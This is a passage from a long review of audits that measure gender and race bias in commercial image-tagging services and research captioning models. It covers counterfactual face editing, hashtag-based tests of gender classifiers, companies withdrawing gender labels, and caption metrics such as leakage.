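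Later research models still labeled people as animals. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) had several models choose among about 1,000 labels for faces taken from videos. They counted a result as harmful if most of the top five labels were animals such as apes, pigs or cockroaches. One of the models, BLIP-2, produced harmful results for 44.5% of the faces with darker skin and 6.7% of those with lighter skin.

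The test is easy to fail because "people" and "face" were the only labels that clearly meant a human being. A model could rank both first and still fail if its next three labels were kinds of monkey. This probably inflates the failure rates for everyone, but it doesn't explain why the rates differ so much.

A blocked label has a rate of zero for every group, so it passes any test of group fairness, even if the underlying model is biased. The 2023 check could therefore show that Google and Apple still weren't labeling most primates, but not whether their models would still make the original mistake.

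### Changing a face in steps

*Gender Slopes* (Joo and Kärkkäinen, 2020) used hundreds of thousands of edited photographs instead of the single overlay. Joo and Kärkkäinen searched Google Images for 129 occupations, adding words such as "male" or "Asian" to get a more varied set, and collected 64,500 pictures. They then changed the apparent gender or race of one face in each picture by degrees and sent the results to Amazon, Google, IBM Watson and Clarifai. Unlike the Chicago portraits, these photographs contain uniforms, tools and workplaces, which are visual cues for occupation tags.

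The editing software was an encoder-decoder network. The encoder compressed a face into a list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilt the face from that list plus a separate number for gender. During training, another network predicted the person's gender from the list, and the encoder was adjusted to make those predictions fail. This left little information about gender in the list, so the decoder had to rely on the separate number. The researchers could then change that number to make the same face look more feminine or more masculine. A second model did the same for race, between Black and white.

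Joo and Kärkkäinen wanted to measure counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing only a person's gender or race should leave the output the same. For any two settings a and a′ and any photograph x:

P(label | x, gender set to a) = P(label | x, gender set to a′)

They made seven versions of each photograph for gender, with settings from −2 (most feminine) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (most masculine), and five for race. For each label, they calculated the share of photographs that received it at each setting and divided this by the share at 0. They plotted the results against the settings and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is their metric:

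b = Σ aₖ(zₖ − z̄) / Σ aₖ²

Here aₖ is the setting, zₖ is the share divided by the neutral version's share, and z̄ is the average of the zₖ. Suppose a service returns "nurse" for 11.2% of the most feminine versions, 10% of the neutral ones and 8.8% of the most masculine ones, with the shares for the other four settings on a straight line between them. Then zₖ falls from 1.12 to 0.88 over four units of aₖ, so the slope is −0.06.

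The metric uses only whether a label appeared, not its confidence score, though a longer version of *Gender Slopes* reports that using the scores made little difference. The paper's plots number the seven versions from −3 to 3 instead of −2 to 2. If the regressions used that numbering, each slope represents a larger total change, so the slopes are more useful for comparing labels than for measuring effect size.

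### The slopes

The next table gives all the gender slopes the paper lists for Amazon and Google, and a selection of the many it lists for Watson and Clarifai. A negative slope means the label was more common on feminine faces.

| Service | More common on feminine faces | More common on masculine faces |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | nurse −.031 | attorney .113, executive .055 |
| Google | fashion model −.262, model −.261, secretary −.140, nurse −.073 | blue-collar worker .056, spokesperson .040, engineer .038 |
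| Watson | anchorperson −.213, television reporter −.155, nurse −.046, workman −.041 | scientist .254, sociologist .213, cardiologist .140, military officer .107 |
| Clarifai | secretary −.273, receptionist −.268, model −.211 | film director .342, machinist .192, surgeon .087, scientist .070 |

Most of these follow familiar stereotypes, with a few exceptions such as Watson's "workman". Amazon also tended to give its two masculine labels to congressmen, but their suits and haircuts could have been the reason. Here the clothes and hair were the same in every version, so the face alone can affect those labels. The effect for "nurse" is small, however. Across the full range, Amazon's slope amounts to a change of only 12% to 19% of the neutral rate, depending on the numbering.

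A race slope is positive if the service used the tag more on whiter faces and negative if it used the tag more on Blacker ones. Amazon had no race slopes large enough to list, and Google had only "beauty" (.060). Clarifai used "beautiful" (.074), "fine-looking" (.048) and "pretty" (.039) more on whiter faces, which agrees with the 2018 audit. It used "musician" (−.063) and "cheerful" (−.044) more on Blacker faces.

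Watson's largest race slopes were for the labels "woman orator" (−.690), "President of the U.S." (−.367) and "first lady" (−.323), all of which it returned more often for Blacker faces. Photographs of Barack and Michelle Obama in the training data would explain at least the last two. Watson also returned "scientist" more often for Blacker faces (−.183), so it doesn't simply assign the more prestigious jobs to white people.

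Joo and Kärkkäinen conclude that the services were generally less sensitive to race than to gender. That may be true, but a one-unit change in race may be less visible than a one-unit change in gender, which would produce the same result.

A slope is also an average across photographs, so it can hide violations of counterfactual fairness, which applies to each photograph. If making faces more masculine removed "nurse" from 500 pictures and added it to 500 others, the slope could be zero even though the service had treated 1,000 people inconsistently.

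A more serious problem is that the original pictures were unbalanced. About 86% of the nurses were women, and 92% of the chief executives were men. Giving most of the nurses a masculine face therefore required a bigger edit than giving them a feminine one. If bigger edits leave more visible flaws, and flaws make a service less likely to return any occupation, "nurse" would become rarer on masculine faces even if gender had no effect on the service's output. Separate slopes for pictures that originally showed men and those that originally showed women would help test this, but the paper doesn't report any.

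### What else changes with the face

The researchers tried to limit their edits by pasting back only the skin of the face, which left the hair and background unchanged, and by holding features such as age and smiling fixed. But the pasted skin would include any makeup, and the gender model was trained on photographs of celebrities. If the women in those photographs wore more makeup than the men, the model could have learned to add it when making a face more feminine. Some of the slope for "model" or "receptionist" might then be a response to makeup.

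*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compares observational tests, which use existing photographs, with experimental ones, which change one feature and hold the others as constant as possible. In an observational test on portraits of members of parliament, commercial programs that classify faces as male or female made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women. But almost none of the light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair, so the effects of skin color and hair length were hard to separate.

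The team generated 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Online workers rated each face for gender, skin color, age, hair length, facial hair, makeup and smiling. The team used these ratings, not the intended features, as the correct answers.

The researchers tested two classifiers of their own, since a commercial one could change without warning. On the parliamentary portraits, both did worst on dark-skinned women, just as the commercial programs had. On the artificial faces, skin color had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all mattered. The portrait results suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, while the artificial-face results suggest adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

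This doesn't show that the commercial programs are free of bias, because the team didn't test them on the artificial faces. All four authors list an affiliation with AWS, which sells face analysis. The observational result still matters because, if dark-skinned women more often have short hair, they will be subject to more of the errors whatever the cause.

Editing the artificial faces also had side effects. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which probably made him easier to recognize as a man and hid any difficulty the long hair would have caused. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. The researchers could adjust for beards because the workers had rated facial hair, but they couldn't adjust for earrings, which nobody had rated. Joo and Kärkkäinen avoided both longer hair and earrings by editing only facial skin, but they report no ratings that would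 show whether makeup or stubble changed.

Small side effects of editing could easily distort the results. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used 18,000 artificial faces to measure how strongly CLIP associates a face with words such as "friendly". Smiling affected these associations more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. The largest differences were between individual faces of the same race and gender, which is another reason not to rely on a single pair.

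Newer editing software still makes unrequested changes. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) counted about 25 per 100 instructions, with more on men's faces than on women's.

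## Self-described gender and the withdrawal of gender tags

The audits described so far sorted everyone into men and women. In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker instead grouped photographs by the gender hashtags people had put on their own Instagram posts, such as #transman and #nonbinary. Over the next three years, Google stopped returning gender labels, IBM closed its image recognition service and Microsoft retired its gender classifier, while Amazon and Clarifai kept theirs.

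### Two kinds of gender output

Scheuerman and colleagues began by studying the documentation and demos of ten services. Eight had a face analysis function that returned one of two genders. Clarifai called them "masculine" and "feminine", and the other seven used "male" and "female". The large American companies left out race, while Clarifai, Kairos, Face++ and Betaface included it.

A gender classifier divides a total probability of 1 between two answers and returns the more probable one, which therefore always scores at least 0.5. A tagging model scores each tag separately. For a photograph of a young woman beside a statue, Clarifai's classifier gave 0.500002 for feminine and 0.49997 for masculine. Clarifai's tagging model returned both "boy" (0.91) and "girl" (0.904), and both "child" and "adult". The statue may have contributed to this.

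The two functions can also give different results within one company. Amazon's classifier scored one photograph 0.992 for female, while its tagger gave the tag "female" only 0.612. An audit of a company's face analysis therefore can't replace an audit of its tags.

### Photographs grouped by hashtag

For the main test, the researchers collected 350 public photographs for each of seven hashtags, 2,450 in all. Each photograph had to show a single face, at least three-quarters visible, without obvious filters. They ran the photographs through four companies' classifiers and calculated the true positive rate, or recall. They counted "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman, and "male" as correct for #man and #transman.

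| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Amazon classified 134 of the 350 trans men as female. According to the paper's text, Microsoft had the best result for trans men, but the paper's figures show that Clarifai did better. Microsoft's perfect score for women is based on a count of only 100 photographs, which is probably a misprint.

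The zeros in the last row follow from the design of the classifiers, which have only two possible answers, both wrong for someone who is neither a man nor a woman. Including that row lowers Amazon's accuracy from 87% on the 1,400 photographs with one of the first four hashtags to 50% on all 2,450.

The Chicago portraits could not have produced these findings, because their sitters had only two genders to choose from. But Instagram photographs vary in makeup, clothing, lighting and the subject's age, and any of these could also vary by hashtag. One of the trans men, for example, had long wavy hair, winged eyeliner and red lipstick. People may also be more likely to use #transman early in their transition, when their followers may not yet know they are trans. The table is good evidence that the classifiers made more mistakes on photographs like these, but it can't separate the effect of the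 face from that of everything else in the picture.

Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that the companies' training data left out trans people. That may be true, but a classifier that judges gender by appearance would make many of the same mistakes with any training data. The hashtags also record gender imperfectly. Some of the men in the #man group may be trans, which would, if anything, make the gap look smaller than it is.

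Giving up standard portraits also meant that nobody can repeat the test on newer versions of the services, because the researchers destroyed the photographs afterward to protect the people in them.

### Tags for the same photographs

The researchers also read the tags that five services, now including Google, returned for 100 photographs per hashtag. Microsoft tagged a woman in a low-cut red dress as "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man". It tagged a muscular trans man as both "man" and "woman", and a trans woman wearing fuchsia lipstick as "boy".

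Words for women were also more likely to specify gender. The services returned "actress", "starlet" and "halter (women's top)", while the only comparable masculine tags were IBM's "muscle man" and "male person". The paper gives examples but no counts, so readers can't tell from it whether trans people received contradictory tags more often than others.

Unlike the classifiers, a tagger can avoid assigning a gender by returning only "person". Scheuerman and colleagues recommend this, along with tags for visible features such as beards, makeup and dresses. They argue that these tags would often suit customers better, since a cosmetics company presumably wants to reach people who wear makeup, whatever their gender.

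### What the companies withdrew

Google removed its gender labels in February 2020. Hanley and colleagues quote its explanation that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", and its promise to return labels like "person" instead. When Barlas and colleagues sent the 597 Chicago portraits to Google again in August 2021, they got no words for gender or age, and they didn't get "person" for any of the portraits. Google's new tags included "human body" and "mammal", but the paper doesn't break these down by race or gender.

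IBM announced in June 2020 that it would stop offering facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. It closed its tagging service to new users in January 2021 and scheduled it to shut down that December. The shutdown removed all of IBM's tags, including the gendered ones, so it isn't evidence of a decision about gender in particular.

Microsoft retired gender and emotion detection from its face analysis service. Elivanova (2025), in *Privacy in Responsible AI*, lists Microsoft's reasons as privacy, possible misuse and the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the last of which has nothing to do with gender. Since 2022 Microsoft has also required customers to get approval before using face identification and several related functions. However, its captions still use gendered words by default.

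### What Amazon and Clarifai still return

As of September 2026, Amazon's *FaceDetail* documentation still lists a predicted gender, along with an age range, emotions and whether the face has a beard or mustache. Amazon recommends using the gender prediction for overall statistics, such as the percentage of women on a social media platform. At the error rates in the Instagram test, a platform with 1,000 men and 1,000 women would appear to have 1,040 women, or 52%, which is close enough for many purposes. The estimate would be less accurate for a platform with many trans users, and the service would count every nonbinary user as a man or a woman.

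Clarifai's *Appearance Gender Classifier*, last updated in December 2023, sorts faces into female and male appearance. Clarifai also describes a demographics service that returns "masculine" or "feminine", an age band and one of seven categories of "multicultural appearance", including Black, White and East Asian. Its general tagger, by contrast, returned only one word about race in the portrait audits, "multicultural".

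Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, tested both companies' classifiers on photographs of 200 people with Down syndrome and 200 without, half of each group male and half female. The paper is from the proceedings of a 2023 conference, so the test is older than its publication date suggests. The table shows the percentage of people whose gender the classifiers got right.

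| Group | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|
| Women with Down syndrome | 100 | 97 |
| Women without | 99 | 98 |
| Men with Down syndrome | 85 | 85 |
| Men without | 94 | 97 |

All the misclassified males with Down syndrome were children or adolescents. Age could therefore explain part of the gap. Of the people with Down syndrome whose ages the researchers knew, 32% were under 20, compared with 20% of the other group.

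The companies' taggers also returned gendered words, sometimes both "man" and "woman" for one person. Clarifai gave women 316 tags about their looks and men 135, and it used "sexy" only for people its classifier had labeled female. These results match those from the Chicago portraits, but they are weaker evidence because the photographs came from stock image sites, web searches and a collection of famous people, and the women in them may have dressed up more than the men.

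### The same portraits three years later

Repeating an audit with identical images avoids that problem, because any change in the tags must come from the service. Barlas and colleagues could do this for Amazon, Clarifai, Imagga and Microsoft. The table below shows approximate numbers of people, out of 307 women and 290 men, calculated from their published precision and recall figures. The services did not guess a gender for the people missing from each row.

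| Service and year | Women tagged as women | Women tagged as men | Men tagged as men | Men tagged as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon 2018 | 267 | 0 | 67 | 62 |
| Amazon 2021 | 132 | 26 | 238 | 0 |
| Clarifai 2018 | 128 | 69 | 290 | 0 |
| Clarifai 2021 | 178 | 81 | 287 | 2 |
| Imagga 2018 | 1 | 181 | 284 | 0 |
| Imagga 2021 | 9 | 148 | 287 | 0 |
| Microsoft 2018 | 13 | 150 | 284 | 0 |
| Microsoft 2021 | 18 | 148 | 287 | 0 |

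By F1 score, Amazon got worse at recognizing women and Clarifai got better. But about 149 of the women Amazon missed in 2021 received no gender tag, and the number of people it tagged as the wrong gender fell from 62 to 26. Clarifai tagged more women as men than before because it assigned gender more often overall. Someone who mainly wants to avoid misgendering people would therefore prefer Amazon's change, even though Clarifai's F1 score for women rose and Amazon's fell.

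Amazon and Clarifai were also less accurate for Black people than for Asian people. The paper reports odds ratios from a logistic regression of 0.81 for Amazon and 0.88 for Clarifai, but these seem to understate the gap. The coefficients match the services' overall accuracy only if they are differences in proportions, and that reading also gives whole numbers of people in every group. On that reading, Amazon got the gender of 68% of Asian sitters and 47% of Black sitters right, and Clarifai got 84% and 72% right. Clarifai's gap had narrowed from 18 percentage points in 2018 to about 13.

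Other tags changed as well:

- Clarifai tagged the looks of 99% of the sitters, up from 72%. Gender accounted for 52% of the variation in how much of each description these tags took up, compared with 44% in 2018.
- Imagga tagged the looks of 94%, down from 98%, and the share of variation due to gender fell from 13% to 5%.
- Clarifai gave an emotion tag to 91% of these neutral faces, up from 76%, and its new emotion tags included "angry".
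- Amazon, which had used no emotion tags in 2018, tagged 15% of the sitters "smile".

Clarifai thus became better at recognizing women, while its tags about looks became more closely tied to gender. The audit compares only two dates, so it can't show when or why any of this changed. A tag that disappeared might still be in a company's vocabulary but no longer score high enough on these faces to be returned.

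### What remains when gender tags go

Removing gender tags reduces misgendering. In August 2021, Microsoft tagged about 148 of the women as men, while Google, which had removed its gender tags, tagged none. Removal also takes away the easiest thing to measure, so Barlas and colleagues had to leave Google out of their comparison of gender accuracy.

Deleting "woman" from the vocabulary would not stop other tags from differing between men and women, as "smile" did in Google's labels for the congressional portraits. A service could still describe women's hair and men's jobs.

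The 2021 audit didn't test whether Google's tags still have such differences. Google's only tag for looks, "beauty", had disappeared, but its clothing tags for the portraits had grown from one to 11, and its new hair tags included "cornrows". An auditor could compare how often men and women get each of these tags, because the sitters' own answers about gender are still available. With ordinary photographs, the auditor would first need another source for people's gender, and a company that has stopped recording gender may find it harder to notice such differences itself.

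### Should a description name gender or race?

Hanley and colleagues distinguish three reasons for leaving identity terms out of alt text. The software may be wrong, a photograph may not be able to show the category, or the term may be irrelevant to the picture. Better software helps only with the first. Their example is a wheelchair, which is visible and fairly easy to recognize, but mentioning it could still draw unwanted attention to someone's disability in a photograph about something else.

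Facebook relied mainly on the second reason when it excluded gender, which it called "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than what a photograph shows. A mistake can seriously hurt the person in the picture. In the Instagram study, a genderqueer person told readers in a caption not to use "girl" or "she", and every service with a gender classifier labeled the person female. Several trans people in the study wrote about their distress when others misgender them in daily life.

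The opposing argument is that sighted people see these cues anyway. The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York tells its staff to share whatever is visible with people who can't see it, and warns that worries about political correctness can lead them to withhold information. Its guidelines allow gender terms where gender is "clearly performed and/or verifiable", while the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago requires gender to be both evident and verifiable. Both museums prefer skin tone to racial terms unless they know the person's race. Museum staff can look up the people in a collection of 2,500 works, but this would be impractical for the 350 million images a day that Facebook users were uploading.

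*Beyond Visual Perception*, the 2025 study of Be My AI, gives some evidence of what blind users want. One of its 14 interviewees had enjoyed learning from a description that her friend was East Asian, because "as a blind person, you don't know that all the time". Another reported that the app had described a short-haired woman only as "a person". The study lists this as one of the app's problems with gender, though it is what Google promised its customers. All 14 interviewees were active users of the app, so the study shows that some blind people want this information but not how many.

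The study proposes that the app pass questions about identity to sighted human assistants, who can draw on context and cultural knowledge. That might reduce mistakes, but an assistant who doesn't know the person still has to guess from the photograph. Hanley and colleagues point out that human describers can also impose terms that people wouldn't choose for themselves. They also consider using facial recognition to name people who have agreed to it, and perhaps adding the gender listed on their profiles. This would help mostly with friends and public figures, and it could pressure people to accept facial recognition to avoid being described wrongly.

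Some blind people are also at risk of being misgendered. Hanley and colleagues cite interviews by Bennett and colleagues with 25 screen reader users who were people of color, nonbinary or transgender. All but one thought that automated descriptions would be more respectful if they described appearance instead of presuming identity. A description such as "long hair and a beard" lets listeners draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do.

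However, listeners would have far fewer cues than sighted viewers, and the company would still choose those cues. Facebook removed "man" and "woman" but kept "beard" and "jewelry". If a description mentions only a person and red nail polish, a listener may infer from the polish that the person is a woman. A service can also misread appearance. Be My AI got one person's gender wrong after mistaking a hidden ponytail for short hair.

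## Measuring stereotypes in full-sentence captions

Captions are harder to measure than tags because they mention only a few things in a picture, can use any word for them, and often describe what people are doing. A captioning model can leave out a woman's necktie, call her a "girl", describe her less warmly than it would a man, or say she is a nurse when nothing in the picture suggests it. Researchers therefore need measures for omissions, word choice, tone and unfounded inferences.

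Every captioning system in this section is a research model, not a commercial service. Wang and colleagues say in their 2022 captioning study that they were developing measures, not auditing the model they used. Several studies also retrained the models or looked inside them, but an auditor with suitable human-captioned photographs could apply most of the measures to a commercial service.

Most of the studies use Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of more than 120,000 everyday photographs from Flickr. Paid online workers wrote five captions for each photograph, and captioning models trained on these captions also learn any stereotypes in them.

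### Wrong words for gender

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) measured how often captions use the wrong word for someone's gender. It compared several models on COCO photographs whose human-written captions mentioned a man or a woman but not both. Men outnumbered women in these photographs by about three to one. The table gives the percentage of captions with the right gender, the wrong gender, or only neutral words such as "person".

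| Model | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46 | 34 | 20 | 75 | 4 | 21 |
| Trained on equal numbers of men and women | 48 | 34 | 19 | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| Equalizer | 57 | 13 | 30 | 59 | 5 | 36 |

The standard model described a third of the women as men. Training it on equal numbers of images of men and women hardly reduced this error, perhaps because one gender still outnumbered the other in particular scenes, such as photographs with umbrellas.

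Equalizer, the researchers' own model, had two extra training goals. When the researchers covered the person with a blank patch, the model had to give "man" and "woman" equal probability. When the person was visible, it had to give one word a clearly higher probability than the other, though it could still use "person". These goals cut the errors for women by more than half and also made the model name men's gender much less often.

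An error rate does not count stereotyped guesses that happen to be right. When human captions mentioned a person and a motorcycle, they used a masculine word 40% of the time, while the standard model did so 81% of the time. If the rider was a man, a masculine caption counts as correct even if the model inferred his gender from the motorcycle.

To look for such guesses, the researchers blanked out one small square of a photograph at a time and recorded which square mattered most to the word "man". That square was on the person in only 40% of photographs for the standard model and 51% for Equalizer, so both models often relied on something else.

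The gender labels are also imperfect because they come from the captions. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, checked 5,413 labels made by the same rule against their own annotations. The two agreed for 66% of the photographs and disagreed for 1%. The remaining third included photographs of people too small to judge and photographs of people of both genders.

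### Comparing captions by skin color

Zhao and colleagues made their annotations because COCO doesn't record skin color or gender. They paid online workers to label 28,315 people in 15,762 photographs. Three workers judged each person's gender as male or female and rated their skin type from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Workers could also answer "unsure" to either question. The labels therefore record how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify.

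By these labels, 61% of the people had lighter skin (types 1 to 3) and 8% had darker skin, while 47% were male and 24% female. A darker-skinned woman was the main person in 226 photographs (1.4%), and a lighter-skinned man was in 23 times as many.

The researchers then compared captions from six models for the 10,969 photographs whose main person was clearly lighter- or darker-skinned. They first scored the captions by comparing them with the human-written ones. Four of the models had slightly higher CIDEr scores, which are based on shared runs of words, for photographs of lighter-skinned people. The gaps were 2 to 3 points, against overall scores of 94 to 120. None of the six showed a clear gap in SPICE scores, which measure whether captions mention the same objects, attributes and relationships.

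Even the small CIDEr gaps may not be caused by skin color. Darker-skinned people appeared more often outdoors and near vehicles, and lighter-skinned people more often indoors with objects such as sinks and potted plants. If models describe kitchens better than streets, they will get higher scores for lighter-skinned people on average. The published margins of error also cover only differences between training runs, so they don't account for the chance that these 1,096 photographs of darker-skinned people were unusually hard to caption.

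### Matching the photographs

To account for the differences in content, Zhao and colleagues paired photographs with similar scenes. They covered every person with a patch of average color and used an image recognition network to turn what remained into a list of numbers. They matched each photograph of a darker-skinned person with the photograph of a lighter-skinned person whose list was closest, and kept the most similar 40% of pairs, which left 876 photographs.

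As a check, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart with the people still covered. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random photograph from one group above a random photograph from the other, so guessing would score 50%. After matching, the score was 45%, with a margin of error of 9 points, compared with 55% before matching. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the second classifier was trained on only 700 matched photographs, while the first was trained on more than 9,600 unmatched ones.

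The patches also hid clothing and expressions, which captions often describe. The researchers did not match people by gender. In the full set, men were the main subject of 65% of the photographs of darker-skinned people and 53% of those of lighter-skinned people, so words such as "boy" or "girl" could help separate the groups.

They compared the tone, meaning and vocabulary of the captions for the matched photographs. A program scored tone from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). To compare meaning, they trained a classifier on numerical summaries of whole sentences. To compare vocabulary, they trained another on which of 100 common words appeared in each caption. The table shows the results for human captions and three of the models.

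| Captions written by | Tone: lighter minus darker | Groups told apart by meaning (%) | Groups told apart by vocabulary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.015 | 69 | 62 |
| FC (older model) | 0.010 | 56 | 66 |
| AoANet (newer) | 0.010 | 56 | 68 |
| Oscar (newer, most accurate) | 0.006 | 54 | 64 |

People described lighter-skinned subjects more positively. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and both averages were barely above the program's cutoff for positive text. The models' captions were mostly neutral, which left less room for a difference in tone.

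The vocabulary of the models' captions distinguished lighter-skinned from darker-skinned people at least as well as that of the human captions. AoANet, for example, used "road" more for darker-skinned people, even where the scenes looked similar to those it called a "street". But the words that best distinguished the groups in its captions also included "bathroom" for lighter-skinned people and "sink" for darker-skinned people, which looks more like a remaining difference between the photographs than a stereotype.

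Zhao and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are likely to differ more in word choice. The evidence is weak, since Oscar, which had the best captions of the six models, had a smaller vocabulary difference than FC.

They also searched for racial and cultural terms. One model used them in 14 captions, and for 10 of these, none of the human captions of the same image did. For instance, it described a farmers' market as a street scene with a Mexican restaurant. Such inventions are too rare to affect an average much, so an auditor has to look for them directly.

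### How much a caption gives away about gender

A caption can be stereotyped even if its word for gender is correct. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, measure this by hiding the gender words and testing whether the rest of the caption gives the person's gender away. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace words such as "woman", "he" and "actress" with a placeholder.
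2. Train a classifier to guess the gender of the person in the photograph from what is left.
3. Score each new caption by the classifier's confidence if its guess is right, and 0 if it is wrong, then average the scores.
4. Do the same with human captions of the same photographs, using a separately trained classifier, and subtract.

For N captions, with sᵢ as the classifier's confidence and cᵢ as 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one:

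leakage = (1/N) × Σ sᵢcᵢ

LIC = leakage of the model's captions − leakage of the human captions

LIC stands for Leakage for Image Captioning. A positive value means the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human-written ones do. Here is an invented example with four photographs.

| Photograph | Guess from model's caption | Score | Guess from human caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
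| Woman cooking | woman, 0.9 | 0.9 | woman, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Man on a motorcycle | man, 0.8 | 0.8 | man, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Woman at a desk | woman, 0.7 | 0.7 | man, 0.6 | 0 |
| Man walking a dog | woman, 0.6 | 0 | woman, 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.60 | | 0.35 |

LIC is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, or 25 on the paper's 100-point scale. If the captions contained no clues to gender, the classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so leakage would be 0.25. The test needs equal numbers of men and women because otherwise the classifier could do well by always guessing the more common gender.

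People tend to use more varied words than models, which could make the comparison unfair. The researchers therefore substituted another placeholder for any word in the human captions that the model never used.

All nine models they tested had a positive LIC. The table shows four of them, with the gender error rate for comparison.

| Model | Gender errors (%) | Leakage: model | Leakage: people | LIC |
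|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3 | 43.2 | 39.5 | 3.7 |
| Oscar | 1.4 | 48.5 | 39.3 | 9.2 |
| NIC+ (Equalizer without its extra goals) | 12.9 | 46.7 | 39.5 | 7.2 |
| Equalizer | 7.7 | 51.3 | 39.5 | 11.8 |

Equalizer made fewer gender errors than NIC+ but had the highest leakage of all. Hirota and colleagues found that it tended to add words associated with the gender it had predicted, such as "suit" and "tie" for a man who was wearing neither. Its training therefore appears to reduce or increase bias depending on whether only gender errors or only leakage is measured.

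But a caption can leak gender without stereotyping. If a woman is wearing a dress, a caption that mentions the dress is accurate and also reveals her gender. Subtracting the human score corrects for this only if people and models mention clothes equally often. Uninformative captions can also get good LIC scores. A program that wrote "a person standing" for every photograph would have a leakage of 25. After the word replacement, the human captions would consist almost entirely of placeholders, so their leakage would probably be close to 25 too. The program's LIC would then be near 0, better than any of the nine models. NIC, which had the lowest LIC of the nine, also wrote the least accurate captions.

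The choice of classifier also affects the result. When the classifier was based on a different language model, NIC's LIC fell from 3.7 to −0.8, though Equalizer still had the highest score. The results for skin color are even less certain. LIC ranged from 4.5 to 8.6 across the nine models, but the test set had only 220 photographs, and with another classifier the range was 0.3 to 4.3.

LIC doesn't show where an association came from either. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, use the caption "a woman is holding a knife" as an example. The model may have predicted "woman" because of the knife, or "knife" because of the woman. Their alternative measure scores the two directions separately by hiding the gender words and predicting gender, then hiding the object words and predicting the object. It weights each result by how common the objects and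 genders are.

They tested it on BLIP, a research captioning model, by hiding more and more of the person in each photograph, which should force BLIP to rely on the surroundings to predict gender. Their score for bias in that direction, from surroundings to gender, rose steadily from 10 to 33, while LIC went from 11 to 9, back to 11 and then to 0. Their measure also has a weakness: it treats the object as the only informative part of the sentence when calculating weights.

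Another of their tests shows that counting objects can miss bias in the rest of the sentence. They selected human-written captions in which men and women appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs. In the most uneven set, 45 of the 50 men with beds were lying down and 45 of the 50 women with beds were sitting. Measures that counted only genders and objects detected no bias, but a classifier given the full sentences predicted gender correctly about 89% of the time.

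### Five harms in one caption

These measures detect differences, but they don't show what is wrong with those differences. Katzman and colleagues describe four types of representational harm, as well as the harm of imposing an identity on individuals. In the captioning study, Wang and colleagues count all five as representational harms.

If a photograph shows a doctor in her forties wearing a hijab and a model captions it "a pretty girl working as a nurse", the caption could do all five kinds of harm.

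| Harm | Meaning | In this caption |
|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | Putting someone in an identity category without their consent | It assigns her a gender she was never asked about |
| Reifying social groups | Treating the link between appearance and a group as natural and fixed | It treats gender as something a photograph can show |
| Stereotyping | Repeating an oversimplified belief that keeps a group in a lower position | It turns a female doctor into a nurse |
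| Erasing | Failing to recognize a group, or things tied to its identity | It leaves out the hijab |
| Demeaning | Presenting a group as less worthy of respect | It calls a grown woman a girl |

A gender error rate would count this caption as correct. LIC would probably register "pretty" and "nurse", but it would mask "girl" before the caption reached the classifier. "Pretty" would raise a sentiment score, and a search for slurs would find nothing. Comparing the caption with human ones would catch "nurse" if people had written "doctor", but the missing hijab only if they had mentioned it.

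Fixing one harm can also make another worse. Katzman and colleagues point out that removing words for social groups avoids imposing identities on people but can erase those groups.

### Searching for each harm separately

Wang and colleagues tried to measure each harm in more than one way, using a research model called VinVL on 17,360 COCO photographs. For unfounded inferences, they looked for words that described something invisible, were more specific than the picture justified, or named something that wasn't there. They found that 65% of the captions contained at least one such word.

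They call this figure an upper bound, and it is probably far too high. A real object would count as invented if it was missing from the human labels. Their dictionary also treated "street" as more specific than "road", which made ordinary captions look like unfounded inferences. A person still has to read the captions to decide which errors repeat a stereotype.

To measure omissions, they tested whether captions mentioned the same kind of object equally often for different groups, after adjusting for the object's size and position in the picture. The captions mentioned ties less often when the main person was a woman and dresses less often when the main person was a man. Some of the dresses were worn by people in the background, and leaving those out may be reasonable. Failing to mention a tie that a woman is wearing is a better example of a biased omission, similar to the missing hair labels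 for congressmen.

They started with the 500 most common types of object and found differences by gender for 23 and by skin tone for 20. At the significance level they used, 500 tests would produce about 25 differences by chance alone. Not every type had enough photographs to test, so the expected number is somewhat lower, but many of these differences could still be due to chance.

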